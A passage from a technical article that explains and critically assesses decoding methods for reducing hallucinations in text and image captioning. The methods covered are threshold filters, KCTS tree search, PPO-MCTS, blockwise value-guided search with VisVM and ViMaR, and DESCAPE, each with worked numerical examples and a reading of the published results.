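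q(z) = p(z) / Z if V(z) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

Z is the total probability of the tokens that pass. Among all rules that exclude the same tokens, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the generator, ln(1/Z). At a threshold of 0.5, "1912" fails, and the other two tokens keep their three-to-two ratio, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

The program draws a batch of candidate tokens from the generator and keeps the first one whose value meets the threshold. If none does, it keeps the one with the highest value.

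The filter changes the probabilities most in this example because it removes the generator's most likely token. In many other places, every token would pass and the filter would change nothing, whereas the other two rules shift the probabilities whenever the values differ.

"The early" becomes more probable under all three rules at these settings, and the filter doubles its probability. A vague phrase is harder to get wrong than a specific year, so a scorer that only penalises false statements should rate it highly. "1915" is still more probable here, but if the generator had no reliable date to offer and "1915" had a value of only 0.3, multiplication would make "the early" the most probable token, at 0.39, and the filter would remove every other token. A cautious writer might also choose the vague phrase, but this lowers the hallucination rate by giving the reader less information.

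#### The limit on unnecessary interventions

Any filter will sometimes block a text that would have turned out fine. In the example, the filter blocks all the good texts that continue with "1912", which are a fifth of the texts with that continuation and 22% of all good texts.

Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on such unnecessary interventions. Let P be the share of the generator's unguided texts that end well. Among those texts, the share whose value ever drops below the threshold is at most

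c / (1 − c) × (1 − P) / P

(The paper writes the second factor as an average over prompts, which comes to the same thing.)

The proof tracks the odds of a bad ending, (1 − V) / V, as the text grows. Among texts that end well, these odds stay the same on average. In the example, they start at 0.54 / 0.46 = 1.17, and after the next token they are 4, 0.25 or 0.67. Among texts that end well, the three tokens have probabilities of 0.22, 0.52 and 0.26, the same numbers as in the multiplication rule, so the average is again 1.17. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity with this property rarely climbs far above its starting point. A value below c means odds above (1 − c) / c, so the limit follows.

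If 90% of unguided texts end well, a threshold of 0.5 disturbs at most 11% of the texts that end well, and a threshold of 0.2 disturbs at most 2.8%. If only 46% end well, as in the example, the upper limit for a threshold of 0.5 is 117%, which is uninformative because the share can't exceed 100% anyway.

The proof assumes exact values, but a trained scorer only estimates them, so Einbinder and colleagues add a calibration step. They collect safe responses from the unguided generator, record each one's lowest score, and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of these responses would fall below it. With 999 responses and a target of 5%, at most 49 may fall below the threshold. The chance of interfering with a new safe response is then at most 5% on average, however bad the scorer is, provided the new prompts resemble the calibration prompts. A bad scorer leads to a low threshold, so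 the filter catches fewer unsafe responses.

#### Safety results, and the step to hallucination

Einbinder and colleagues tested their filter on harmful responses rather than false ones, using three open generators (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B) and three collections of safety prompts. At a similar level of safety, the filter's output stayed closer to the unguided text than the output of competing rules, with comparable or better helpfulness. The measured rate of unnecessary interventions stayed close to the target.

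In one comparison, the filter raised the share of harmless responses to about 93% on all three collections, from between 76% and 86%. With the exponential rule, the share was between 80% and 91%. These results are hard to compare because the filter was allowed to disturb between 45% and 85% of safe responses, while the exponential rule ran at 0.2, the weakest strength in the paper's main experiments. Llama 3.1 8B also both labelled the scorer's training data and judged the results, so the absolute figures may be too high.

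The same experiment added random noise to the scores. When the noise was twice as large as the scores' own variation, between 87.5% and 94.5% of the filter's responses were still harmless. This fits the filter's design, because an error has no effect unless it pushes a score across the threshold. Near the threshold, though, a small error can change the probabilities sharply. If the scorer in the bridge example rated "the early" at 0.49 instead of 0.6, the filter would remove it and the probability of "1915" would rise from 0.6 to 1. Under the exponential rule, the same error would only lower the probability of "the early" from 0.23 to 0.19.

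Using the filter against hallucination is therefore an extrapolation. The mathematics applies to any yes/no reward, but long answers would be difficult because few are completely right. In the earlier 30-claim example, the value starts at 0.04, so nearly every early token would fail a threshold of 0.5, and the program would keep falling back on the highest-scoring token. Under the formula, disturbing at most 10% of the good answers requires a threshold of about 0.004. Judging one sentence or claim at a time would give the filter a more reasonable starting value, although a limit set for each sentence would not hold for the whole answer.

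### Looking ahead with tree search

All three rules commit to a token based on one score. That is fine if the score is an accurate forecast, but RIPA's scores do little to predict later errors. Choi and colleagues developed RIPA for KCTS (Knowledge-Constrained Tree Search), which explores possible continuations before committing to a token.

It uses Monte Carlo tree search. The text so far is the root of a tree, each branch adds one token, and the program grows the tree through repeated simulations. Each simulation has four steps:

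1. *Selection.* Starting at the root, the program follows the branch with the highest selection score until it reaches a point that it has not explored yet.
2. *Expansion.* The generator proposes its most probable next tokens there, and each becomes a new branch.
3. *Evaluation.* The scorer rates the text up to that point. KCTS uses RIPA's score here instead of a full rollout.
4. *Backpropagation.* The program adds the new score to the running average of every branch on the path back to the root.

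The selection score of a branch is

average value + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the generator's probability for the token, n is the number of visits to the branch, and N is the number of visits to the point where the branch starts. The first term favours branches that have scored well. The second favours tokens with a high P that the program has rarely tried, and it shrinks as n grows. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms.

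In one of the paper's dialogues, the user asks whether goldendoodles, a cross between golden retrievers and poodles, have worked out as guide dogs for people with allergies. According to the reference text, their coats don't shed, which reduces dander. The reply generated with FUDGE was that they are "very popular with people with allergies", which the reference doesn't support. The reply generated with KCTS was that they are a great breed for people with allergies because their coats do not shed.

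Suppose both methods have written "Yes, they are" and the next token is either "very", with probability 0.5, or "a", with probability 0.4. RIPA gives "very" a score of 0.6 and "a" a score of 0.7. Multiplication then favours "very", by 0.30 to 0.28. Five simulations with c = 1 might go like this (the probabilities and RIPA scores are again invented):

| Simulation | Selection score of "very" | Selection score of "a" | Text that RIPA rates | Its rating | New average |
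|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | very | 0.6 | "very": 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.57 | very popular | 0.1 | "very": 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.69 | a | 0.7 | "a": 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 1.10 | a great | 0.8 | "a": 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 1.05 | a great breed | 0.9 | "a": 0.80 |

Unvisited branches start with an average of 0, and the root starts with one visit. In the second simulation, "very" scores 0.6 + 0.5 × √2 / 2 = 0.95. The search follows that branch one token further, to "popular", which lowers the branch's average. From the third simulation on, the other branch scores higher.

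After the last simulation, the program picks the branch with the most visits, which here is "a", with three visits against two. The chosen token becomes the new root, and the process starts again for the next token. KCTS runs 50 simulations for every token, with c = 3 and the generator's 50 most probable tokens as branches.

### What KCTS achieved

Choi and colleagues tested KCTS with Flan-T5-XL, an open generator with 3 billion parameters. The scorer was the same model with a small set of added weights, 0.21% of the original number. The tasks were to continue conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia, a dialogue dataset that pairs each reply with a passage from Wikipedia, and to summarise CNN and Daily Mail news articles from the CNN/DM dataset. In the dialogue task, the generator and the scorer both received the passage paired with the correct reply, called the "gold" knowledge.

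Choi and colleagues scored the summaries with two automatic measures, UniEval and MFMA. UniEval, which they also used to check their training data, measured agreement with the source. Higher is better in every column.

| Scorer's training | Decoding | Dialogue, UniEval | Summaries, UniEval | Summaries, MFMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unguided sampling | 75.7 | 86.0 | 64.6 |
| Random truncation (FUDGE) | Reweighting | 83.5 | 90.6 | 71.4 |
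| Copied labels (NADO) | Reweighting | 81.1 | 93.7 | 72.0 |
| Random truncation | Tree search | 83.9 | 94.3 | 71.3 |
| RIPA | Reweighting | 87.9 | 96.6 | 85.1 |
| RIPA (KCTS) | Tree search | 91.8 | 96.0 | 85.4 |

In dialogue, changing the scorer from truncation to RIPA helped more than adding tree search. The change of scorer added 4.3 points under reweighting and 7.9 under tree search. Tree search added 3.9 points over reweighting with RIPA, but only 0.4 with truncation. In the summaries, tree search with RIPA was no better than reweighting with RIPA, which needs much less computation.

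The gap between the unguided generator and the other methods is harder to interpret because the unguided replies were sampled randomly at a temperature of 1. Choi and colleagues describe reweighting as taking the token with the highest product, and the tree search takes the most visited branch. Part of the increase from 75.7 to 83.5 may therefore come from removing randomness, which greedy decoding could also do without a scorer. The comparisons between guided methods don't have this problem.

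Fine-tuning the generator also worked better than guiding it. Flan-T5-XL fine-tuned on the dialogue task scored 95.2, higher than all the guided versions, and ChatGPT scored 96.2 without guidance. Guided decoding has the advantage of leaving the generator's other abilities intact, but these results don't show that it is the best way to get grounded replies when training is an option.

#### Guiding only the beginning

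If one error leads to more, as the snowballing research suggests, guiding the first few tokens should also reduce errors in the rest. Choi and colleagues tested this by using KCTS to generate the start of each dialogue reply and ordinary unguided sampling to finish it.

| Guided tokens | UniEval groundedness |
|---|---|
| None | 75.7 |
| First 5 | 85.9 |
| First 10 | 86.4 |
| First 16 | 90.0 |
| All 32 | 91.8 |

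Replies had a limit of 32 tokens, so the last row shows full guidance. Guiding five tokens produced 63% of the total improvement, which matters because each guided token takes a lot of computation. The result also suggests that RIPA's scores predict something about the rest of the reply.

The scores from the paper's own fact-verification classifier are less consistent. It scored the unguided replies at 88.8 and the guided ones at 90.6, 85.4, 92.8 and 98.3, in the same order, so the score was lower with ten guided tokens than with none. A good opening may help by keeping the generator from making a first mistake, or it may start to repeat the reference passage, which the generator then continues.

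#### Human ratings and limits

Three people rated 100 dialogue replies and 50 summaries on a scale from 1 to 3.

| | Dialogue: groundedness | Dialogue: relevance | Summaries: groundedness | Summaries: completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided Flan-T5-XL | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.60 | 2.13 |
| FUDGE | 2.19 | 2.35 | 2.90 | 2.31 |
| KCTS | 2.37 | 2.55 | 2.97 | 2.40 |
| ChatGPT | 2.62 | 2.73 | 2.93 | 2.88 |

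The human ratings put the three Flan-T5-XL versions in the same order as the automatic scores. This is some support for those scores but not independent confirmation, because two of the three raters co-wrote the paper and the third was a postgraduate student at the same institution. The raters agreed well on groundedness in dialogue (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on the completeness of summaries (0.19).

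The search can also fail when the generator proposes nothing better. In another of the paper's dialogues, the user asks whether fish protein powder smells and tastes good, but the reference only discusses how manufacturers process it and whether it is suitable as food. The unguided generator claimed that the powder smells and tastes very good. KCTS dropped the claim about the smell, but still said that the powder "has a good taste".

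Choi and colleagues also tried RIPA on GPT-3.5, a much stronger generator, using the simpler reweighting rule. OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for at most five tokens, which limited the choice. On 100 dialogue examples, reweighting those five tokens barely changed groundedness, which was 94.1 compared with 94.2 without reweighting. Adding candidate tokens from the smaller GPT-2 XL raised the score to 95.2. A generator that already scores 94 has little room to improve on this measure, so the large gains with Flan-T5-XL may not carry over to better models.

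### Reusing the value model from PPO

KCTS needs a scorer trained for the purpose, but some generators have already been trained alongside a value model. Developers often tune language models on human feedback with the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm, which trains both models, but they usually keep only the generator.

*Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) uses the value model in a tree search called PPO-MCTS. The search has the same four steps as KCTS. One difference is that the value includes PPO's penalty for drifting from the original model.

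A new branch also starts with its parent's value instead of 0. PPO values can be in the tens, so if an explored branch had a value of 20, the search would almost never visit an unexplored one at 0 and would behave like greedy decoding. In one test with otherwise identical settings, starting from 0 lowered the success rate from 86.7% to 78.8% and made the texts much more repetitive.

That test was to continue a negative opening in a positive tone, using GPT-2-large after PPO training. It included several alternatives:

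| Method | Positive continuations |
|---|---|
| PPO generator, ordinary sampling | 52.4% |
| Value model, one token at a time | 62.5% |
| Best-of-N, chosen by the reward model | 72.2% |
| Tree search with the reward model | 81.0% |
| Tree search with the value model | 86.7% |

The last two rows support using value models, since only the scorer changed between them. The comparison with one-token scoring is less fair because that method considered ten tokens at each step, while the full search considered 50 and ran 50 simulations. With ten tokens and ten simulations, tree search reached between 63% and 84%, depending on the temperature settings. Looking ahead therefore seems to help, but hardly at all at the least favourable settings.

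Liu and colleagues also report that best-of-N brought no improvement, at 51.5%, when they used the value model to select the output. The value model was probably the problem, since PPO doesn't train it to match the reward of a finished text, and best-of-N with the reward model did much better. Longer PPO training was also competitive. With nine times as many additional steps, ordinary sampling reached 86.3%, although the text was less fluent.

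The other tests covered toxic language, helpful and harmless chat, and commonsense questions. Tree search reduced the average maximum toxicity from 0.188 to 0.124. In the chat test, which used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, human raters preferred responses from tree search slightly more often than those from ordinary decoding.

None of the four tests measured hallucination, though the commonsense questions came closest. A generator wrote a statement of background knowledge for each question, and another model used the statement to answer it. Across five sets of questions, average accuracy was 55.1% without a statement, 58.7% with statements from ordinary decoding and 59.1% with statements from tree search. The reward was how much a statement helped the second model answer correctly, so a false statement that led to the right answer would have counted as a success.

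## Choosing among candidate sentences

Guiding every token requires many scores. KCTS runs 50 simulations before each token, so a 150-token image description would need 7,500 simulations. If the generator instead writes six versions of each sentence, an eight-sentence description needs only 48 scores.

Whole sentences are also easier to score than partial ones. After "A man is holding", the generator could name an object that is in the photograph or one that isn't, and the scorer has to predict which. Once the sentence ends with "a red umbrella", the scorer can compare the claim with the photograph. This matters most for a scorer like CLIP, which doesn't predict how a sentence will continue.

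### Between one token and a whole answer

Mudgal and colleagues' version of blockwise search generates K candidates for each block of M tokens and uses a value model to pick the best one. Systems that choose among sentences end each block at a full stop instead.

With the same number of candidates, blockwise search and best-of-N generate roughly the same amount of text. Blockwise search gets more out of it, because it can follow a good first sentence with a good second one, while best-of-N has to accept or reject a caption whole. Suppose that a caption has eight sentences, that each has an independent 80% chance of containing no false object, and that the scorer never makes a mistake:

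| Method | Captions with no false object |
|---|---|
| One unguided caption | 17% |
| Best of 6 captions | 67% |
| Best of 30 captions | 99.6% |
| Best of 6 candidates for each sentence | 99.9% |

Real systems do much worse than this, because candidates from the same generator tend to share mistakes and scorers overlook some of them.

Mudgal and colleagues compared the two methods using a small version of Google's PaLM 2. When the reward was the length of the reply, blockwise search with 6 candidates did as well as best-of-50. They chose length because a program can measure it exactly, so flaws in the scorer can't distort the result. With rewards for helpful and harmless dialogue, blockwise search clearly beat token-by-token guidance but not best-of-N. It also fell short of best-of-N on summaries of Reddit posts.

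The difference may come from the scorers. Best-of-N used a reward model that matched human preferences on 71% of test pairs from the dialogue data. The value models matched them on only 63%, even though the answers in this test were complete. Blockwise search benefits from choosing more often, but a less accurate scorer can offset some of that benefit.

Longer blocks generally gave a better trade-off between helpfulness and KL divergence. Mudgal and colleagues stopped at 32 tokens, roughly a sentence or two, because longer blocks would have lost the savings over best-of-N. Readers also wait less with blocks, because a program can display the first block as soon as it has chosen it, while best-of-N must finish every candidate answer before displaying anything.

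Blockwise search has also worked well on reasoning problems. For *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), a separate team from the one that built VisVM, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model on 2.5 million reasoning traces. They report that blockwise search, followed by a weighted vote on the final answer, made better use of extra computation than best-of-N or a plain majority vote. Captions are harder because they have no single final answer to vote on.

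### How far selection moves the text

Best-of-N never changes the generator's probabilities directly, but it does change which answers come out. The standard limit on this change, with K as the number of candidates, is

KL divergence ≤ ln K − (K − 1) / K

To see where it comes from, rank every possible answer by its score, and let u be the share of the generator's answers that score lower. For an unguided answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of K answers falls below a given u only if all K of them do, which has probability u^K, so its probability density is K u^(K−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density among the winning answers:

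ln K + (K − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln K + (K − 1) × (−1 / K)

This formula for the KL divergence is exact if no two answers tie, and ties only make the divergence smaller. It gives an upper limit of 0.96 nats for 6 candidates, 2.43 for 30 and 2.93 for 50. A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural. At 2.43 nats, the selected answers are typically about 11 times as probable under best-of-30 as under the generator alone.

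The formula does not depend on the scorer's quality, so picking the best-spelled of 30 captions moves the output as far from the generator as picking the most accurate one. A large divergence is therefore not evidence of improvement, although a small one does limit the damage a bad scorer can do.

In blockwise search, the limit applies to each block, so Mudgal and colleagues multiply it by the number of blocks. For eight sentences, the total limit is 7.7 nats with six candidates per sentence and 19.5 nats with 30. Mudgal and colleagues restrict their comparisons to values below 10 because guided text shows clear signs of over-optimisation beyond that point. The real divergence may be well below the limit, but choosing among 30 candidates at every sentence is a much stronger intervention than choosing among 30 finished captions.

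### VisVM's search

Wang and colleagues use this kind of search with VisVM, a copy of the generator with 7 billion parameters and an extra layer that outputs a single number. For each new sentence, the generator generates six candidates, one by greedy decoding and one at each of the temperatures 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the program keeps the candidate with the highest value.

The six candidates aren't always different sentences. If the only two possible tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.1 raises the first to about 98%, so the candidate sampled at that temperature will often be nearly the same as the greedy one. The KL limit also doesn't strictly apply, because it assumes that all the candidates are independent samples from the same distribution, and these are generated at different temperatures.

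The main comparison is with CLIP-guided decoding, which uses the same search and settings but keeps the sentence with the highest CLIP similarity to the image. Wang and colleagues tested two other methods, best-of-30 and a tree search, on one generator. In best-of-30, GPT-4o picked the best of 30 complete captions. The tree search used CLIP for rewards, added six candidate sentences at each expansion, and ran for ten iterations.

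The test used 500 photographs from COCO. Each cell gives CHAIRs first and then CHAIRi, both in per cent.

| Generator | Greedy | CLIP-guided | Best-of-30 | VisVM | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 32.4 / 5.9 | 28.4 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 5.2 | 26.2 / 4.6 | 25.9 / 4.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 35.0 / 5.5 | 29.4 / 4.8 | not tested | 27.0 / 3.7 | not tested |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 30.8 / 5.2 | 27.3 / 3.9 | not tested | 24.5 / 3.3 | not tested |
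| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.2 / 10.1 | 32.2 / 8.4 | not tested | 30.4 / 8.2 | not tested |

With LLaVA-Next-7B, VisVM produced 31 fewer captions with false objects than greedy decoding did, out of 500. It beat best-of-30 by only four or five captions and lost to tree search by one or two. A rate of about 26% measured on 500 captions has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so this test is too small to rank those three methods. The advantage over greedy decoding is much more convincing because it is larger and appears with all four generators.

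On MMHal, another hallucination benchmark, LLaVA-Next-7B hallucinated in 52% of its answers with greedy decoding, 49% with CLIP guidance, and 39% with VisVM.

Guidance beat retraining here, unlike in the KCTS dialogue tests. VisVM had a CHAIRs of 30.4%, compared with 35.2% for CSR, the best of the three fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5 that Wang and colleagues tested.

Choosing the best of 30 captions lowered CHAIRs surprisingly little, from 32.4% to 27.1%. If the captions were independent and each had a 32.4% chance of containing a false object, almost every set of 30 would include one with no false objects, and a perfect scorer would reduce CHAIRs to nearly zero. The generator probably makes the same mistake almost every time on some photographs, but GPT-4o may also have missed errors or ranked a more detailed caption with an error above a plainer one without.

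More candidates helped the blockwise methods. Wang and colleagues sampled every candidate at temperature 0.5 and raised the number per sentence from 2 to 4, 8 and 16. CHAIRs kept falling whether CLIP or VisVM chose the sentence, and VisVM's lead over CLIP grew. With 8 candidates, VisVM did about as well as CLIP with 16.

#### Which captions people preferred

Ten people compared captions for 200 photographs without knowing which method had produced which caption.

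| VisVM compared with | VisVM preferred | Tie | Other method preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 75.8% | 5.4% | 18.8% |
| CLIP-guided decoding | 62.4% | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| Best-of-30 | 60.2% | 9.6% | 30.2% |
| Tree search | 44.9% | 15.2% | 39.9% |

GPT-4o made the same comparisons on 1,000 photographs. It preferred VisVM's caption in 61.5% of the comparisons with greedy decoding, 58.7% with CLIP and 56.8% with best-of-30, even though GPT-4o had picked the best-of-30 captions itself. Against tree search, VisVM won 45.3% of the comparisons and lost 43.1%.

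The human raters' instructions listed five criteria (richness, accuracy, harmlessness, creativity and clarity), so their preferences aren't a measure of hallucination. A long, vivid caption could win despite a false detail, which might explain why VisVM's lead over best-of-30 is large in the human ratings and tiny in CHAIRs.

### Does looking ahead help?

Wang and colleagues attribute VisVM's success to foresight, meaning that it avoids sentences that would lead to hallucinations later. Foresight may explain some of the fall in CHAIRs, but it isn't needed to explain most of it. CLIP scores only the current sentence, yet CLIP-guided decoding achieved between 56% and 89% of VisVM's reduction, depending on the generator. For LLaVA-Next-7B, CLIP-guided decoding lowered CHAIRs by 4.0 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for VisVM.

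VisVM compares more favorably with CLIP on CHAIRi. CLIP achieved only 31% of VisVM's reduction with LLaVA-Next-7B and 39% with LLaVA-OneVision, but 68% and 89% with the other two models.

In the one-step experiment described earlier, each scorer picked only the opening sentence. VisVM's choices led to three or four fewer captions with a false object in 500 than CLIP's, a gap that could easily be chance. If foresight mattered a great deal, its effect should be largest at the opening, because the rest of the caption is still to come. In the full search, VisVM's lead over CLIP was larger, at 1.8 to 2.8 points depending on the generator, so small gains from foresight may have accumulated.

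That lead could also arise because VisVM is a full vision-language model, which may score the current sentence more accurately than CLIP does. Training the same model with a discount of 0 would separate the two explanations, because it would then predict only the current sentence's CLIP score. Wang and colleagues compared VisVM with CLIP, but not with a model trained this way.

Tree search provides some independent evidence that looking ahead helps. It used CLIP's rewards without a value model, but generated possible continuations of a sentence before choosing it, and CHAIRs fell from 28.4% to 25.9%. However, it also evaluated far more text than CLIP-guided decoding, so the improvement may come from the larger number of candidates.

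VisVM's predictions are also limited because its input doesn't include the earlier sentences. The generator's later text depends on those sentences, including any mistakes in them, so VisVM can only predict what usually follows a sentence like the current one.

This allows repetition, as in the caption of the wet road junction. Its opening sentence describes a rainy day, and four of the other eight sentences also mention rain or raindrops.

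### What the value does to caption length

Because VisVM predicts a sum of normally positive scores, it could in principle favour sentences that tend to come early in long captions. The numbers suggest that something slightly different happened. VisVM gave the rainy-day sentence a value of 2.27. The highest CLIP score among the three candidates shown for that photograph was 0.26, so 0.227 is a plausible average for the caption's sentences. With a discount of 0.9, eight such sentences have a total value of

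0.227 × (1 − 0.9⁸) / (1 − 0.9) = 1.29

An endless series of them has a value of 0.227 / 0.1 = 2.27, which matches VisVM's figure. This may be because VisVM never learned that captions end. Every training example contains a sentence and the one after it, and Wang and colleagues describe no examples of a caption ending.

If so, the length problem is smaller than it first appears for comparisons between two sentences, because VisVM forecasts an endless caption after both. It could still affect the decision to stop. Some candidates may be empty, which ends the caption, while others add a sentence, and the published algorithm doesn't specify a value for an empty candidate. If the program sets that value to 0, the caption will continue as long as any of the six candidates contains another sentence.

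Wang and colleagues report how many objects the captions cover, but not how long the captions are. The captions they print for the road junction have about 185 words with VisVM, 135 with CLIP guidance and 200 with greedy decoding. For a photograph of a motorcycle carrying bananas, the caption has about 130 words with VisVM and 95 with CLIP guidance, in five sentences each. These examples suggest that VisVM might favour longer sentences than CLIP guidance does, rather than more sentences, but two hand-picked examples can't establish a pattern.

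Extra length tends to raise CHAIRs, so it can't explain the lower hallucination rates. It could explain some of the human preference for VisVM over CLIP, since the raters had instructions to value rich descriptions.

Adding a second scorer can control length. When Mudgal and colleagues guided dialogue towards helpfulness, the replies became longer. Subtracting a length score kept them at their original length, but the guided replies then won fewer comparisons for helpfulness. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that combines several value models and changes their weights at every block, so that the objective doing worst counts most. The method was not designed specifically for hallucination, but a captioning system could use it with separate scorers for accuracy, completeness and length.

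### ViMaR: choose a caption, then repair it

VisVM's search scores several candidates at every sentence, including places where the generator's first attempt was fine. Deria, Dukre and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Stage Value-Guided Inference with Margin-Based Reward Adjustment*, introduced ViMaR to save some of this work. It combines best-of-N with a limited blockwise search:

1. *Choosing a caption.* The generator writes 30 complete captions, six at each of five temperatures, and the value model picks the one with the highest value.
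2. *Repairing it.* The program looks for sentences that match the image poorly and for objects that the caption has missed. For each of these places, the generator writes 30 candidate sentences, and the one with the highest value goes into the caption.

Suppose the best of the 30 captions describes a kitchen accurately, except for a sentence about a cat that isn't there. Best-of-N would have to keep the false sentence or choose another caption. ViMaR can replace only that sentence.

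This depends on finding the right sentences. Deria and colleagues mention low confidence and missing objects as signs, but their algorithm treats the search as a single step and doesn't specify a detector or a cut-off. A false sentence that the model generates with high confidence could go unchanged. Detecting which objects a caption has missed also requires some source of information beyond the value model's single number.

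The value model is also used differently in each stage. It was trained on single sentences, much as VisVM was, but in the first stage it scores whole captions. In one printed example, it gave two captions values of 2.34 and 1.64, while VisVM's values for three candidates all lay between 2.22 and 2.29. Deria and colleagues interpret the wider spread as a sign that their model distinguishes better between candidates. However, a wide spread is only useful if the candidates are ranked correctly, and multiplying every value by ten would widen the spread without changing which candidate is chosen.

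#### Results

With LLaVA-Next-7B, ViMaR had the lowest hallucination rates of the methods that Deria and colleagues compared:

| Decoding | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | MMHal hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 32.4% | 5.9% | 52% |
| CLIP-guided | 28.4% | 5.5% | 49% |
| Best-of-30 | 27.1% | 5.2% | 45% |
| VisVM | 26.2% | 4.6% | 39% |
| ViMaR | 23.1% | 4.1% | 35% |

Deria and colleagues probably copied the results for every method except ViMaR from Wang and colleagues instead of running the methods again, since the figures are identical. If so, ViMaR may have been tested on different photographs from the other methods, because Wang and colleagues drew their 500 photographs from COCO's 2014 validation set, while Deria and colleagues name the 2017 set. The two papers also describe the VisVM search differently, with 6 candidates per sentence in one and 30 in the other.

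The lead over VisVM is only 3.1 points, or 15 or 16 captions out of 500. If the two methods were equally good and each were tested on a separate random set of 500 photographs, a gap at least that large would still appear about a quarter of the time. The improvement over greedy decoding is 9.3 points, which is too large to dismiss as chance.

In a blind comparison on 300 photographs, people preferred ViMaR's caption to VisVM's 64.0% of the time and to the greedy caption 69.7% of the time. With GPT-4o as the judge, ViMaR won 73.8% of comparisons with greedy decoding but only 49.3% of those with VisVM. Both tests allowed ties, and the published figures give only ViMaR's wins, so ViMaR may still have won more often than it lost against VisVM in the GPT-4o test.

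Deria and colleagues also report better results with LLaVA-OneVision, a generator whose text was not used to train the value model. The abstract of the conference version, published at NeurIPS 2025, adds a third generator, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. If these gains hold up, a value model for captions may not need retraining for every generator, as the tests with text-only models also suggested.

#### The margin rule

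ViMaR's value model learns from CLIP scores, like VisVM, but Deria and colleagues change the reward for weak sentences. They set a threshold τ of 0.16, which about 17% of the training examples fall below. With δ as a sentence's CLIP score, the formula in the June 2025 preprint is

reward = δ if δ ≥ τ, and τ − δ otherwise

The paper describes this as a penalty that grows as the score falls further below the threshold. But the printed term, τ − δ, is positive below the threshold and gets larger as the match with the image gets worse, so it would need to be δ − τ to act as a penalty.

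| CLIP score of the sentence | Plain CLIP reward | Formula as printed | Penalty as described |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 (the average) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| 0.003 (the lowest) | 0.003 | 0.157 | −0.157 |

Under the formula as printed, the worst sentence in the data gets almost as high a reward as one that just meets the threshold. Any sentence with a CLIP score below 0.08 gets a higher reward than it would without the rule.

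A misprint seems the most likely explanation. The preprint's appendix refers to a negative reward, and the conference abstract calls the rule a penalty. But the training code could still have used either sign, and ViMaR's good results don't rule out the printed one. One in ten training examples scores below 0.143, so a good share of the affected sentences lie just under the threshold. Both versions of the formula cut the reward for those sentences to roughly zero. The printed version could therefore have discouraged many weak sentences while rewarding a few terrible ones.

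The sign also affects caption length. Under the printed formula, every sentence increases the predicted sum, so adding text always raises the score, whereas a true penalty makes a badly matched sentence lower it.

The main experiments don't isolate the effect of the rule in either form. ViMaR's value model learned from about 23,000 photographs, two and a half times as many as VisVM's, and about twice as many sentence pairs. Its training data also included the reference caption for each photograph, and its search has a different structure. Any of these differences could explain the lower hallucination rate. To measure what the rule contributes, researchers could train two value models on the same data, one with the margin rule and one without, and use both in the same search.

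## Scorers built from the generator's own signals

External value models such as VisVM take a lot of work to build, so several methods published in 2026 try to get a usable score from the generator itself.

In the snowballing tests, GPT-4 identified most of its own false claims when given them in isolation, so it had information that it didn't use while writing. A scorer might be able to get this information from the generator's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. A small network called a *probe* could read them during decoding. The information might also appear in the generator's answers when it is prompted to check a phrase, and a small scorer could learn to imitate those answers.

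### Measuring how much a word depends on recall

Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) introduce DESCAPE in *Look Before You Leap*. It builds on earlier evidence that language models retrieve facts mainly in their middle layers, in components called MLPs. To find the layers that matter most, the researchers took trivia questions the generator had answered correctly, set the MLP outputs of seven neighbouring layers at a time to zero, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. It fell most when they zeroed layers 12–18 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and layers 20–26 in Mistral 7B.

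The signal for a candidate token z compares its normal probability p with its probability p₀ when those MLPs are off:

δ(z) = ln p(z) − ln p₀(z)

If switching them off lowers a token's probability from 0.60 to 0.03, δ is ln 20, or about 3.0.

The signal stays near zero for words like "the" and rises for names and numbers. Ryu and colleagues also found that false tokens produce very high values more often than other tokens do, so they treat a spike as a warning. This finding is weaker than it looks because it compares the false tokens in wrong answers with all the other tokens in the same answers. The false tokens are probably mostly names and numbers, while the others include many function words, so the signal may distinguish factual content from function words rather than false facts from true ones.

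Calculating δ directly means running the generator twice for every token, so DESCAPE uses a three-layer probe that predicts it from a hidden state and the candidate token. Beam search then keeps the five best unfinished texts according to the sum of these token scores:

score(z) = ln p(z) − 0.5 × max(0, δ − 3) + bonus

The bonus is 0.3 if δ is at least 0.5 but below 3, and zero otherwise. One example question in the paper is which Northern European country has had the best school test results since 2015. Suppose "Finland" has a probability of 0.5 and a δ of 6, while "Estonia", the correct answer, has a probability of 0.3 and a δ of 2. Their scores are −2.19 and −0.90, so "Estonia" now ranks higher.

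DESCAPE's results are best compared with ordinary beam search, which also kept five texts:

| Generator | Decoding | TruthfulQA | FreshQA | FActScore | NQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Beam search | 44.9 | 33.8 | 44.9 | 24.4 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DESCAPE | 48.5 | 33.2 | 67.2 | 23.4 | 55.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Beam search | 42.6 | 32.8 | 48.2 | 13.7 | 58.4 |
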